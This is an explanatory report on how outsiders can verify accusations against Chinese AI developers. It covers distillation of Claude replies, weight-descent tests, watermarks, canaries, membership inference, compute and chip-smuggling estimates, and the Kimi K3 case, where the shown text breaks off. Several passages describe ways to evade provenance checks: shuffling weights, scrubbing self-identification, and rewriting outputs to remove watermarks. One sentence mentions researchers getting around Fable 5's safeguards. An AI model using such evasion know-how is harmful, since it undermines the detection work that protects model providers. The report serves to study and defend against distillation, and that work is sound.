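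DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have mattered even though they would be only about a tenth of V3's fine-tuning set. Some of the prompts used Claude as a judge, and judging takes few exchanges. For R1, DeepSeek trained the model that assigns rewards on 66,000 pairs of answers, and 150,000 exchanges would be enough to compare that many pairs twice.

Anthropic wrote that the rapid progress of Chinese developers depends "in significant part" on capabilities they extracted from American models, but it published no measurement. In its June letter about Alibaba, it forecast that such attacks would help Chinese companies sooner match the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of that ability. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggests how modest gains might grow (CNAS, 2026). MiniMax claims that its M2.7 model was the first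 to assist in its own training, so better coding skills taken from Claude could speed up work on the next model. This is plausible, but it relies on MiniMax's description of its own product.

Reuters reported in November that China's wider use of distillation could undercut American curbs on chip sales, because Chinese developers can build on the abilities of their American rivals' models. Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the AI data company Sapien, told Reuters in July that distillation transfers "selected capabilities" and leaves the student model weaker than its teacher.

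The accused company could directly measure how much the replies from American models helped by fine-tuning two copies of its model, one with the replies and one without, and comparing their scores. DeepSeek did much the same when it measured the benefit of learning from R1. Outsiders could run a rough version on an open-weight model to estimate how much 150,000 of Claude's replies can help. Only the company could run the comparison on its own model and data, and it would first have to admit that it had the replies.

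## Traces of training data and parent models in a released model

Outsiders can test a released model without seeing its developer's records. If the weights are open, outsiders can compare them with the weights of other models and compute the probability the model assigns to any text. If the model is only available through an API, they can send it prompts and study the replies.

Tests of whether one model was derived from another look for distillation or descent. A model descends from another if its developer started training from the other model's weights instead of random values. A developer can distil a model without copying its weights, so a test for descent may miss distillation.

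### Self-identification

Models made by companies other than Anthropic sometimes answer "I am Claude" when users ask their name. Training on Claude's replies could cause this, but so could a hidden instruction placed before the question. A screenshot is therefore weak evidence unless other people can reproduce the answer.

A reproducible answer can still have an innocent cause, such as chatbot text that the developer's crawler picked up. *Model Maps* (2026), a paper on tracing which earlier models contributed to new ones, reports that Anthropic noticed Claude 4 repeating false claims that originated with Claude 3, and concluded that it had accidentally collected Claude 3's text from the web.

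A developer that distilled Claude can easily stop its model from calling itself Claude by deleting every training reply that mentions the name, or by fine-tuning the model on a few examples with its own name. A model calling itself Claude is therefore weak evidence of distillation, and the absence of this behaviour is almost no evidence against it.

### How alike two models' answers are

Comparing many answers gives a verifier more evidence, but raw similarity can be misleading. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured how much models' next-token predictions differed. CodeLlama, which Meta fine-tuned from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 than two separately trained models did. A verifier who ranked models by similarity to Llama 2 would have cleared CodeLlama before the two unrelated models.

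To judge whether a similarity is unusual, a verifier needs a baseline. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) built one from control models, which are probably unrelated to the suspect model. They sent the same random prompts to the suspect, its possible parents and the controls, and counted how often each model's first output token matched the suspect's. Their test identifies a candidate as the parent only if it matches the suspect significantly more often than every control does.

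On more than 600 small open models, 90–95% of the test's accusations were correct, and it found 80–90% of the models that were derived from another. In the larger benchmark, 383 of 531 models were derived, so an investigator with little prior reason to suspect a model should expect a larger share of accusations to be false.

Sending more prompts identified more of the derived models but also made a larger share of the accusations wrong. Suppose a suspect matches its alleged parent on 45% of prompts and the closest control matches on 42%. With 1,000 prompts, the p-value is about 0.09, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 9% of the time. With 3,000 prompts, it is about 0.01, which counts as significant. But a real three-point gap might only mean that the suspect and its alleged parent were trained on similar data.

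The choice of controls matters even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, the share of correct accusations fell to 55% on one benchmark and below 10% on the other, which included specialised medical and coding models. Nikolić and colleagues did not test cases where developers alter a model's outputs to avoid detection.

Output tests are better at finding a model's family than its exact parent. *TokenPrint* (2026) describes a test on five models that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning other companies' open models on R1's answers. The original model was among the two closest matches in all five cases but was the closest in only one.

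### Whether two models share an ancestor

Open weights allow a much stronger test of descent, because the order of the units within a neural network's layers is arbitrary. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, does not change the model's output. If two models were trained from different random starting values, a unit in one should resemble the unit at the same position in the other only by chance. If the units match position by position, the models almost certainly share an ancestor.

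Zhu and colleagues turned this into a test with a valid p-value. They measure the similarity of two models' weights, then shuffle the units of one model at random and measure again. Suppose the original order gives a higher similarity than each of 99 shuffles. If the models were unrelated, the original order would be just another random order, and it would give the highest of the 100 similarities only 1% of the time. The p-value is therefore 0.01, whatever data the developers used.

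The researchers applied three tests based on this idea to 21 models of the same design and found all 69 related pairs. The developer of one of these models had copied Llama 2's weights and then trained the model on another 750 billion tokens. The researchers confirmed that Miqu, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descended from Llama 2. Two models they trained on the same data from different random starting values did not look related.

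A developer could defeat the basic test by shuffling the units before release, which takes almost no effort. Zhu and colleagues built a second version that first matches up the corresponding units in the two models. It works on models of different designs, and it still detected the relationship after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. Its p-values have no mathematical guarantee, but they were as expected on 141 unrelated pairs.

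Neither version of the test detects distillation. If a developer starts from its own random weights and then trains on Claude's replies, the resulting model counts as independent of Claude. Outsiders also could not run the test against Claude, because only Anthropic has Claude's weights.

### The dispute over Pangu Pro and Qwen

In July 2025 a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community accused Huawei of building its open-weight model Pangu Pro by copying the weights of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen-2.5 14B into a new design and continuing to train them. Unlike Qwen-2.5 14B, Pangu Pro has separate groups of weights, called experts, that handle different tokens.

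The evidence came from *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025). Each layer of a language model contains four matrices, called query, key, value and output, which control how the model combines information from earlier tokens. For each matrix, Yoon and colleagues computed the standard deviation of the weights, which measures how spread out they are. Plotting this number layer by layer gives a curve for each type of matrix. They rescaled the two models' curves and calculated the correlation between them, where 1 means identical shapes.

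The correlations between Pangu Pro and Qwen were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. The curves also stayed nearly the same in several models known to descend from others, including one that Alibaba had made by converting an ordinary model into a mixture-of-experts model, much as Huawei was accused of doing.

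Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu Pro, denied the accusation within days, saying it had not built the model by continuing to train another company's model and had followed the licences of the open-source code it used. Critics of the accusation pointed out that unrelated models can also have similar values for this statistic.

The critics' objection is serious. A curve of standard deviations reduces the millions of weights in each layer to a single number, and its shape depends partly on the model's design and training settings, which developers often borrow from each other. Yoon and colleagues accept that the curves reflect design as well as history. In their own comparison, models within the Qwen family, which Alibaba mostly trained separately, had correlations of up to 0.9.

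The paper also gives no false positive rate. Twelve models make 66 pairs, and even if 60 unrelated pairs produced no false alarms, the false positive rate could still be as high as about 5%. An ordinary p-value for the correlation would not help, because it only tests whether two curves are more alike than random numbers would be. For models with 48 layers, a correlation of 0.5 has a p-value of about 0.0003, yet 0.5 is typical of unrelated models, according to the paper.

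Huawei reported training Pangu Pro on 13 trillion tokens, nearly as many as DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. Yoon and colleagues argued that their method is robust because Qwen's pattern survived all that training. This argument is circular, because the pattern survived only if Huawei started from Qwen, which is what they were trying to prove.

Later work has not settled how reliable the statistic is. *modelDNA* (2026) describes a tool that relies mainly on the statistic, but the tool takes its reference ranges from the accusers' own paper. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) reports that existing fingerprints can fail to tell models apart in many ancestry tests.

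The published correlation should raise a neutral reader's suspicion, but it does not verify the accusation. Both models' weights are public, so anyone can run a stronger test. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) describes one that identifies corresponding weights in the two models and calculates a p-value for the match. This test is stronger because similar training settings could produce similar curves but could hardly produce thousands of matching units.

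### Watermarks

Weight comparisons cannot detect distillation, but the teacher model's provider can prepare for it by hiding a watermark in the model's replies. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that uses a secret key. Before the model picks each token, a formula combines the key with the preceding tokens to mark a random part of the vocabulary as "green", and the provider makes green tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the watermark, but anyone with the key can detect it by counting the green tokens.

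A student model trained on watermarked replies picks up a slight preference for the same green tokens. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) shows how to detect this preference by running watermarked text through the student and checking whether the next token it predicts at each position is green.

In their experiment a quarter of the vocabulary was green at each position, and they scored 225,000 tokens. A student that had never learned from the watermarked text would pick a green token a quarter of the time:

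expected green tokens = 225,000 × 0.25 = 56,250

standard deviation = √(225,000 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 205

Suppose the student picks 57,130 green tokens, or 25.4% instead of the expected 25%. This small difference is an excess of 880 tokens, about 4.3 standard deviations, which would occur by chance about once in 100,000 times.

This p-value is valid because the provider chose the key at random. A model that never learned from the watermarked text is no more likely to favor this key's green tokens than those of any other key. The provider could show this by repeating the count with 999 other random keys. If the real key gave the highest count of all 1,000, the p-value would be 0.001, and calculating it would require no knowledge of how the student was trained.

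The correlation of 0.927 between Pangu Pro and Qwen doesn't show how often an independently trained Pangu Pro would score that high, because nobody drew Qwen at random from a set of equally likely alternatives. Measuring that would require training Pangu Pro from scratch many times.

Text that the tester feeds to the student already contains the watermark, and the student may copy it. Sander and colleagues therefore don't count repeated sequences or sequences that appear in the input. Without these rules, one version of their test gave average p-values below 10⁻³⁰ for models that had never been trained on watermarked text.

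With the rules, the test reached a p-value below 10⁻⁵ when only 5% of the student's fine-tuning data was watermarked, even though the testers did not know which replies the student had learned from. If they could only send prompts to the student and read its replies, about 10% of the data had to be watermarked.

Further training weakens the mark. After Sander and colleagues fine-tuned one student again on human-written text, the p-value for detecting the mark rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to about 10⁻⁸, which is still strong evidence. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) reports that students can lose the ability to produce watermarked text after ordinary fine-tuning. A developer could also weaken the mark by having another model rewrite the replies before training on them. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu and Robey (2026) try to make the mark last by using a stand-in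 for the student to choose the tokens that would leave the clearest trace after fine-tuning.

A sceptical government would also have to trust the provider's choice of key. A dishonest provider could try 100,000 keys on an innocent model and publish the one that gave the strongest result. To rule this out, the provider could commit itself to a key by publishing its hash before releasing any watermarked replies. It would later have to show the key to a verifier. Anyone who learned the key could then remove the watermark from new replies or forge it, so the provider would need to change keys regularly.

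### Random canaries

A canary is random text that someone plants in data so that they can recognise it later. For example, a news publisher could hide a random nine-digit number in the code of each web page. To test a model, the publisher compares the probability the model gives to the real number with the probabilities it gives to other numbers the publisher could have chosen.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, proved a simple limit on the false positive rate of this test. If the publisher picks the canary at random from |X| possibilities and accuses the developer only if the model ranks it among the top *k*, then:

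false positive rate ≤ k / |X|

With 1,000 possible canaries and an accusation only when the real one ranks first, the false-accusation rate is at most one in a thousand. That is low enough to persuade even a sceptic who initially puts the chance of guilt at 2%, as long as the test also detects most guilty developers.

Canary strings are hard to detect in a released model. The model may not remember a string it saw only once, and a developer that cleans its data may delete strings that look random. A canary must also be meaningless, so that other people don't quote it and spread it to other pages.

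Developers also shuffle their data at random in ordinary training, and a model tends to remember what it saw late in training better than what it saw early. If a suspect model shows the same pattern of memory as the accuser's model, the suspect probably descends from the accuser's model, because an independent model could not reflect the accuser's random order. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses this pattern to build exact tests of descent that need no planted text. The accuser needs its own training data and may need many tokens of output from the suspect.

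### Membership inference

Membership inference tests whether a text was in a model's training set. Training lowers the model's error in predicting the texts in that set, so an unusually low error on a text suggests that it was included. A provider could run this test on a released model using its logged replies to suspicious accounts.

It is hard to decide what counts as an unusually low prediction error. Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody can establish the false positive rate for a large commercial model, because that would require training the same model again without the text. Comparing the text with others that the model was not trained on does not solve this. Newspaper articles published after training ended, for example, may be harder for the model to predict simply because they discuss events absent from its training data.

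A model can give a higher probability to the real version of a text than to an altered one even if the text was not in its training data. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. Suppose also that a developer removes every Harry Potter book from its training data. The model will still give the real text a higher probability than a version with "Leo Osborne" in it, because the web is full of reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter.

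Chatbot replies pose a similar problem because many resemble each other. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that membership tests often flag texts that merely resemble training data. A model that learned from Claude's answers on public web pages could therefore look as if it had learned from the answers in Anthropic's logs.

A provider could avoid much of this problem by using the randomness of its own model. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the reply a suspicious account received was only one of many the model could have given. The provider could generate 99 new replies to the same prompt, with the same model version and settings, and rank all 100 by the probability the suspect model assigns them. If the suspect model had never learned from the logged replies, the logged reply would rank first for about 1% of prompts,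 or about 100 out of 10,000, give or take 10. If it ranked first for 300, that would be overwhelming evidence that the logged replies had reached the training data.

This test would connect a provider's logs to a rival's model, which the logs alone cannot do. It would require access to the suspect model's probabilities, and it would work only if the account holders had not posted the replies online. It would be much weaker if the developer had rewritten the replies before training on them.

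Zhang and colleagues also accept it as proof when a short prompt makes a model reproduce a long, unpredictable passage word for word, because chance is not a plausible explanation. But a distilled model need not reproduce any single reply, so failing to extract one is weak evidence against distillation.

### Detecting distillation without preparation

Most replies that are now in dispute are already out, so a verifier may have no watermark or canary to look for. The most thorough attempt to detect distillation in this situation comes from Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*. They compare the suspect with an earlier model from the same developer, called the reference, and measure how much better the suspect has become at predicting each possible teacher's answers:

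score = reference's penalty − suspect's penalty

Suppose the penalty fell from 0.90 to 0.60 on one candidate teacher's answers and from 0.85 to 0.70 on another's. The scores are 0.30 and 0.15, so the first candidate is more likely to be the teacher.

When the researchers knew the teacher was among the candidates, the method nearly always identified it. It picked the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 students they trained themselves, and picked R1 from ten candidates for all seven outside models known to have learned from it. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher.

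However, an accuser usually doesn't know whether the teacher is among the candidates. Rawat and colleagues therefore make an accusation only if the best candidate beats the runner-up by more than a threshold, which they set using models with known teachers. When they set the threshold using the same teacher, they found 13 of the 19 students and made no false accusations. When they set it using other teachers, they still found 13, but after they removed the true teacher from the list, they accused a wrong one in 5 of 19 cases.

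The likelihood ratio for a new teacher is therefore about 13/5, or 2.6. A positive result would raise a verifier's prior of 20% to only about 39%. Some of the p-values in the paper are below 10⁻²⁰, but they show that the winner's lead is not an accident of the few hundred prompts, and they don't measure how often an innocent model would produce such a lead.

The method also depends on seeing the teacher's full reasoning. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, they never identified it as the teacher. Leading closed models usually hide their reasoning or show customers only a summary, so outsiders cannot run the full test on the teachers that matter most in the American accusations. The provider can, because it has the full reasoning, but then the public again has to trust the accuser's own test.

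Rawat and colleagues also examined three released models and called the results preliminary. They found signs that Alibaba's QwQ-32B had learned from R1, and that R1 had learned from OpenAI's o1 or an earlier version of QwQ. The evidence on R1 includes a preference for unusual characters that o1 tends to use. But R1's score on this measure was about 13 times the highest score among four models known to have learned from o1. This large difference may be due more to the old DeepSeek model they used as the reference than to o1. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which helped fund the project and has accused DeepSeek of distillation.

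Another approach is to train many comparison models, some on the teacher's reasoning and some without it, and see which group the suspect model resembles. *Poster* (Chen and Du, 2026) did this in a small study with one teacher, and detected every distilled model at a false positive rate set to 2%. That rate applies only if the suspect was trained much like the comparison models, and an outsider cannot check whether it was.

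### Innocent and indirect inheritance

Even a perfect test for a teacher model's text in the training data would not show how the text got there. It could have come from web pages or public datasets, for example. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) traced papers, code and datasets back through several generations of models and found that outside models had influenced new ones through synthetic datasets, filters and teachers. Some developers did not know about these influences until the researchers told them.

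Indirect inheritance can also produce surprising matches. When Rawat and colleagues tested GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, its closest matches were R1 and an early QwQ. OpenAI need not have copied either, since o1 might have influenced all three. The researchers had no suitable reference model for GPT-OSS and considered the result highly uncertain, but a similar result for a Chinese model could easily have led to an accusation.

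Removing a teacher's name and typical phrases may not remove all its influence either. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. They told a model to be obsessed with cats and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats too. They found the effect only when both models started from the same or closely matched weights, so it would rarely help to identify a foreign teacher. The 2026 paper argues that the effect is a by-product of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights.

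The amount and type of inherited text can still help separate accident from intent. A few chatbot answers among trillions of crawled tokens are expected, but a strong watermark in a model's fine-tuning data is harder to explain as an accident. Reasoning that a provider hides from its customers would be stronger evidence of intent, because a crawler could not have found much of it on the web. But a developer might have bought a dataset containing it without knowing where it came from, and the model's weights would look the same whether or not the developer knew.

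## Estimating compute, cost and chips from outside

A model's weights show how big it is, and outsiders can use its size to estimate how much arithmetic its training took. They can then check whether the chips, time and money that the developer reported would have been enough. Two formulas do most of the work:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

cost = chip hours × price per chip hour

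Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. It is usually well below 100%, because chips spend much of their time moving data and waiting for each other.

### DeepSeek-V3 as a worked example

DeepSeek reported that pre-training V3 took 2.664 million chip hours on 2,048 H800s, or about 54 days. An H800 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, the same as Nvidia's H100, and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Calculating the total compute also requires the chips' utilisation, which outsiders can estimate from the model.

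For every token, training takes about six operations per parameter. Two of them help predict the next token, and the other four help work out how to adjust the weight. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on any one token, so the total is:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At their 16-bit peak, DeepSeek's chips could have done about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in the reported time, so their utilisation was about 35%, which is ordinary. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists the size, amount of training text and chip hours of the Swiss open model Apertus, and the same calculation gives about 30%.

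*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reached a similar result with its own formulas, which predicted 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million chip hours for V3. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million hours in total. The formulas predicted a cost of $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's figure, because they assumed a lower price for computing.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some people have doubted DeepSeek's figures. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip hours to train, about 11 times as many as DeepSeek reported for V3. The difference in design explains most of this gap, which can look suspicious at first. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters on every token, about 11 times as many as V3 uses, and the two models were trained on similar amounts of text.

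The number of training tokens is the weakest input, because the weights don't reveal it. If DeepSeek had trained V3 on twice as much text, the true cost would be about twice as high, but the released file would be the same size. A common rule of thumb, 20 tokens per parameter, gives 13.4 trillion for V3, close to the reported 14.8 trillion. But Apertus, with 70 billion parameters, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, over ten times the rule's estimate.

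When a developer publishes most of the inputs, outsiders can estimate the rest. MiniMax disclosed that its Text-01 model uses 46 billion parameters per token and was trained on 11.4 trillion tokens with 1,500 to 2,500 H800s, but not how many chip hours the training took. If the run was as efficient as DeepSeek-V3's, it would have taken about 2.5 million chip hours, or six to ten weeks.

### What the cost figure leaves out

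DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure for V3 consists of $5.328 million for pre-training, $238,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and $10,000 for the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that followed. The $294,000 it later published for R1 covers 147,000 chip hours. R1-Zero used 512 chips for about 198 hours, R1 used the same chips for about 80 hours, and generating training examples took another 5,000 chip hours. MiniMax reported that reinforcement learning for its M1 model used 512 H800s for three weeks and cost about $530,000.

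Like the V3 figure, the R1 figure leaves out earlier experiments. DeepSeek first worked with a smaller model on a different Nvidia chip, the A100, and did not include this work in the cost. Neither figure includes salaries.

Both figures assume rented chips, but a company that owns its chips must pay for them up front. In its *Methodology* for sizing data centres, the research group Epoch AI puts their capital cost at about $38 billion per gigawatt of power for computing equipment. V3's cluster would need 2.5 to 3 megawatts, so building it would cost roughly $100 million. DeepSeek could also use the cluster for other models, so charging its full cost to V3 would be as misleading as ignoring it.

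In their September 2026 advisory, the American security agencies also objected that the $5.6 million excludes the cost of data DeepSeek acquired through malicious distillation, The Next Web reported. The objection is fair, but the sum was probably small. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per exchange and $15 per million tokens, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek would have cost about $2,250. All 16 million exchanges it attributed to the three Chinese companies would have cost about $240,000. The agencies also allege campaigns against Gemini, GPT and Grok models, which would add to DeepSeek's total. DeepSeek would have saved more by not having to develop a model good enough to write those answers.

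DeepSeek may also have had outside help. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China wrote in January 2026 that documents from Nvidia showed the company had given DeepSeek extensive technical assistance (Nellis, 2026, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*). Such help would not appear in a count of chip hours, but it would make DeepSeek's reported efficiency easier to believe.

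### Counting the chips in a country

Analysts also estimate how many chips Chinese developers could have used. They convert each type of chip into H100 equivalents, usually by comparing peak speeds on 8-bit numbers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the main sources:

| Source of compute | H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
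| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk writer separately estimated how much compute China needs to train and run its models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The ranges are so wide that such close agreement must be partly luck.

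Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate for smuggling, 660,000 H100 equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers estimated the total in two ways. The first used indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents were diverted or went missing. The researchers discounted these allegations for exaggeration, then scaled them up on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling, which gave about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each one handles, which gave about 700,000.

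Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged total. In the larger, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, but explicitly allege that only $510 million worth reached China. In the other, Bloomberg reported that the Singaporean company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may not all be in China.

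The estimates also overlap in their methods and evidence. ChinaTalk started from a CNAS (2025) estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, and Epoch AI based part of its model on the same work. When the Supermicro case became public, ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 chips.

Customs records provide a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, though countries often record the same trade differently. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced other routes through universities and Southeast Asian intermediaries.

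These totals can show that restricted chips reached China in large numbers, but they are little evidence about any single developer, because even Epoch AI's lower bound is about 140 times the size of the cluster that trained V3.

### Data centres seen from above

Arms-control negotiators use the term "national technical means" for a state's own ways of observing another state without its cooperation, such as satellites and signals intelligence. Large data centres are good targets for satellites because their chips produce so much heat that operators need chillers, which Epoch AI notes they can hardly hide.

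Epoch AI's researchers use commercial images to count the cooling units and measure their fans. From this they estimate how much heat the units can remove, which gives them the power of the computing equipment. They divide that by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network, to get the number of chips. At a Google site in Omaha they counted seven cooling towers on one building and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit document implied.

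The researchers say that about 80% of their power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. They once mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. Their database also includes only about 46% of the world's AI compute, with a range of 30% to 79%, and misses many sites below 100 megawatts.

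Outsiders can study sites in China this way too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of computing equipment, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The researchers inferred the chip types partly from what Huawei had available, because the roof does not show which chips are inside.

Governments may know much more because they have better satellites and can intercept communications, but third parties can check commercial estimates more easily. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, Epoch AI publishes its method, though without detailed instructions for interpreting the images, while the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies.

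### The reports of smuggled Blackwell chips

Blackwell is the Nvidia chip generation that followed Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H800. The United States has not allowed Nvidia to sell Blackwell chips to China.

In December 2025 the technology news site The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips to develop its next model. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the sources said the chips first went into data centres in countries where Nvidia could sell them, then were dismantled and shipped to China after server companies had inspected them. The Decoder reported that Nvidia said it had no evidence of such "phantom data centers" but followed up on any report of smuggling.

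A senior US official told Reuters in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia Blackwell chips and that the chips were probably at the company's data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips, according to the Reuters story in Arab News. Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond. The Chinese embassy criticised US export controls in general but did not address the claim.

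Neither report included public evidence. Satellite images would be unlikely to provide any, because a few thousand Blackwell chips need only about 2 kilowatts each, or several megawatts in total. That is a small fraction of the power at Huawei's site in the same region.

In November 2026, Unemployment Labs published technical evidence about the chips used to train Chinese models in Will DePue's *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. A chip generates a model's random starting values from a number called a seed. It splits this work among its cores, so the same seed produces a different arrangement of values on a chip with a different number of cores. A trace of the starting values remains in the finished weights. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and arrangements for the ones that best matched each model.

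DeepSeek's V3 matched the older Hopper chips, which the company had said it used. Its V4-Flash and V4-Pro, both released in April 2026, matched Blackwell. Because so many combinations were tested, the best match should be about 8 standard deviations by chance alone. For the six models DePue linked to Blackwell, the best matches ranged from 49 to 1,385. The method's results agreed with the developer's public statement in all 24 cases where one was available.

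Coincidence is therefore not a plausible explanation. The remaining doubt is whether other hardware could leave the same trace. The only alternative DePue identified is specially configured AMD chips, which the United States also restricts. He ruled them out for V4-Flash and considers them very unlikely for V4-Pro.

The trace in the weights supports the official's statement that DeepSeek trained on Blackwells, and other people can repeat the analysis because the weights are public. The trace shows only which chips generated the starting values, but a developer would have little reason to train on different chips afterwards. The trace also doesn't show where the chips were or who owned them. DeepSeek could have rented them in another country, so the claim that it used smuggled chips still depends on unnamed sources.

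DePue also estimated the number of chips, using the same formula as for V3. V4-Pro would have needed about 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for two to three months, but his full range is 750 to 6,000. His full range for V4-Flash is 250 to 4,500.

### Rented chips and scattered sites

A Chinese developer can train a model entirely on chips outside China. Epoch AI left rented foreign capacity out of its smuggling estimate because, as of April 2026, US rules generally permitted such rentals, with restrictions on users and purposes. The US government says that Moonshot both bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*).

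Compute is harder to trace to a developer when it is rented. Epoch AI's database includes two data centres in Malaysia, but satellite images don't show who is renting them, and rental contracts are usually secret. ChinaTalk calls its estimate of rented compute "the mother of all uncertainties". Its author asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would say.

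The author doubted that Chinese developers could use this capacity for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data long distances. A reader objected that this delay should not matter much. That seems right, because chips in a Malaysian data centre mostly exchange data with each other, so the distance to Beijing matters little once the training data has arrived. The reader considered China's restrictions on sending user data abroad a bigger obstacle.

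Splitting a run among several sites makes estimates even harder. An observer who finds one site can measure only part of the total, and each site may be too small to attract attention. If 6,000 Blackwell chips were split evenly among six sites, each site would need about 2 megawatts.

Slow connections between sites normally reduce training efficiency, because the chips must keep exchanging updates. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a company blog post, reports a claim that a Chinese network linking 40 cities achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. This is weak evidence about training a large model. Reinforcement learning is easier to split across sites, because the machines that generate answers don't need constant contact with the machines that adjust the weights.

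### Which claims outsiders can refute

Outsiders can refute a claim if the stated chips could not have done the stated training in the stated time. Even at their full 8-bit speed, H800s would need about 460,000 GPU-hours to pre-train a model of DeepSeek-V3's size on 14.8 trillion tokens. If DeepSeek had claimed 300,000, it would have been wrong about the hours, the tokens or the chips. It claimed almost six times the minimum, which is plausible, but outsiders cannot rule out that it used more.

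Satellite images can disprove some claims about individual sites. If a company claimed to have 100,000 H100s in a building with cooling for 20 megawatts, the claim would be false, because the chips and their servers would need at least 120 megawatts. It would still be false if the cooling estimate were off by a factor of two.

Chip traces can refute a claim that a developer trained a model only on Chinese hardware. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on specialised AI chips. DePue found no Nvidia trace in the weights, which is consistent with the claim but doesn't prove it, because the trace concerns only the start of training. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the related question of whether Meituan could technically have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips.

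Claims about a project's total cost are much harder to refute, since outsiders cannot see how many failed experiments came before the final run. A claim that a developer obtained all its chips legally is similarly hard to refute. Analysts can estimate that China has hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips, but tying any of them to DeepSeek would require serial numbers, shipping records or a witness.

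## A hard case: did Kimi K3 learn from Claude Fable 5?

The dispute over Kimi K3 involves nearly every kind of evidence discussed so far. The US government claims that Moonshot distilled Claude Fable 5 to make K3, and Moonshot denies distilling any other company's model. Both could be wrong, because K3 may have learned from older Claude models but not from Fable.

### The order of events

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards, and on 12 June the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched Fable 5 off for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) was using a script to send the model a greeting about once a minute,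 and the model stopped answering at 6:59 p.m. Pacific time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

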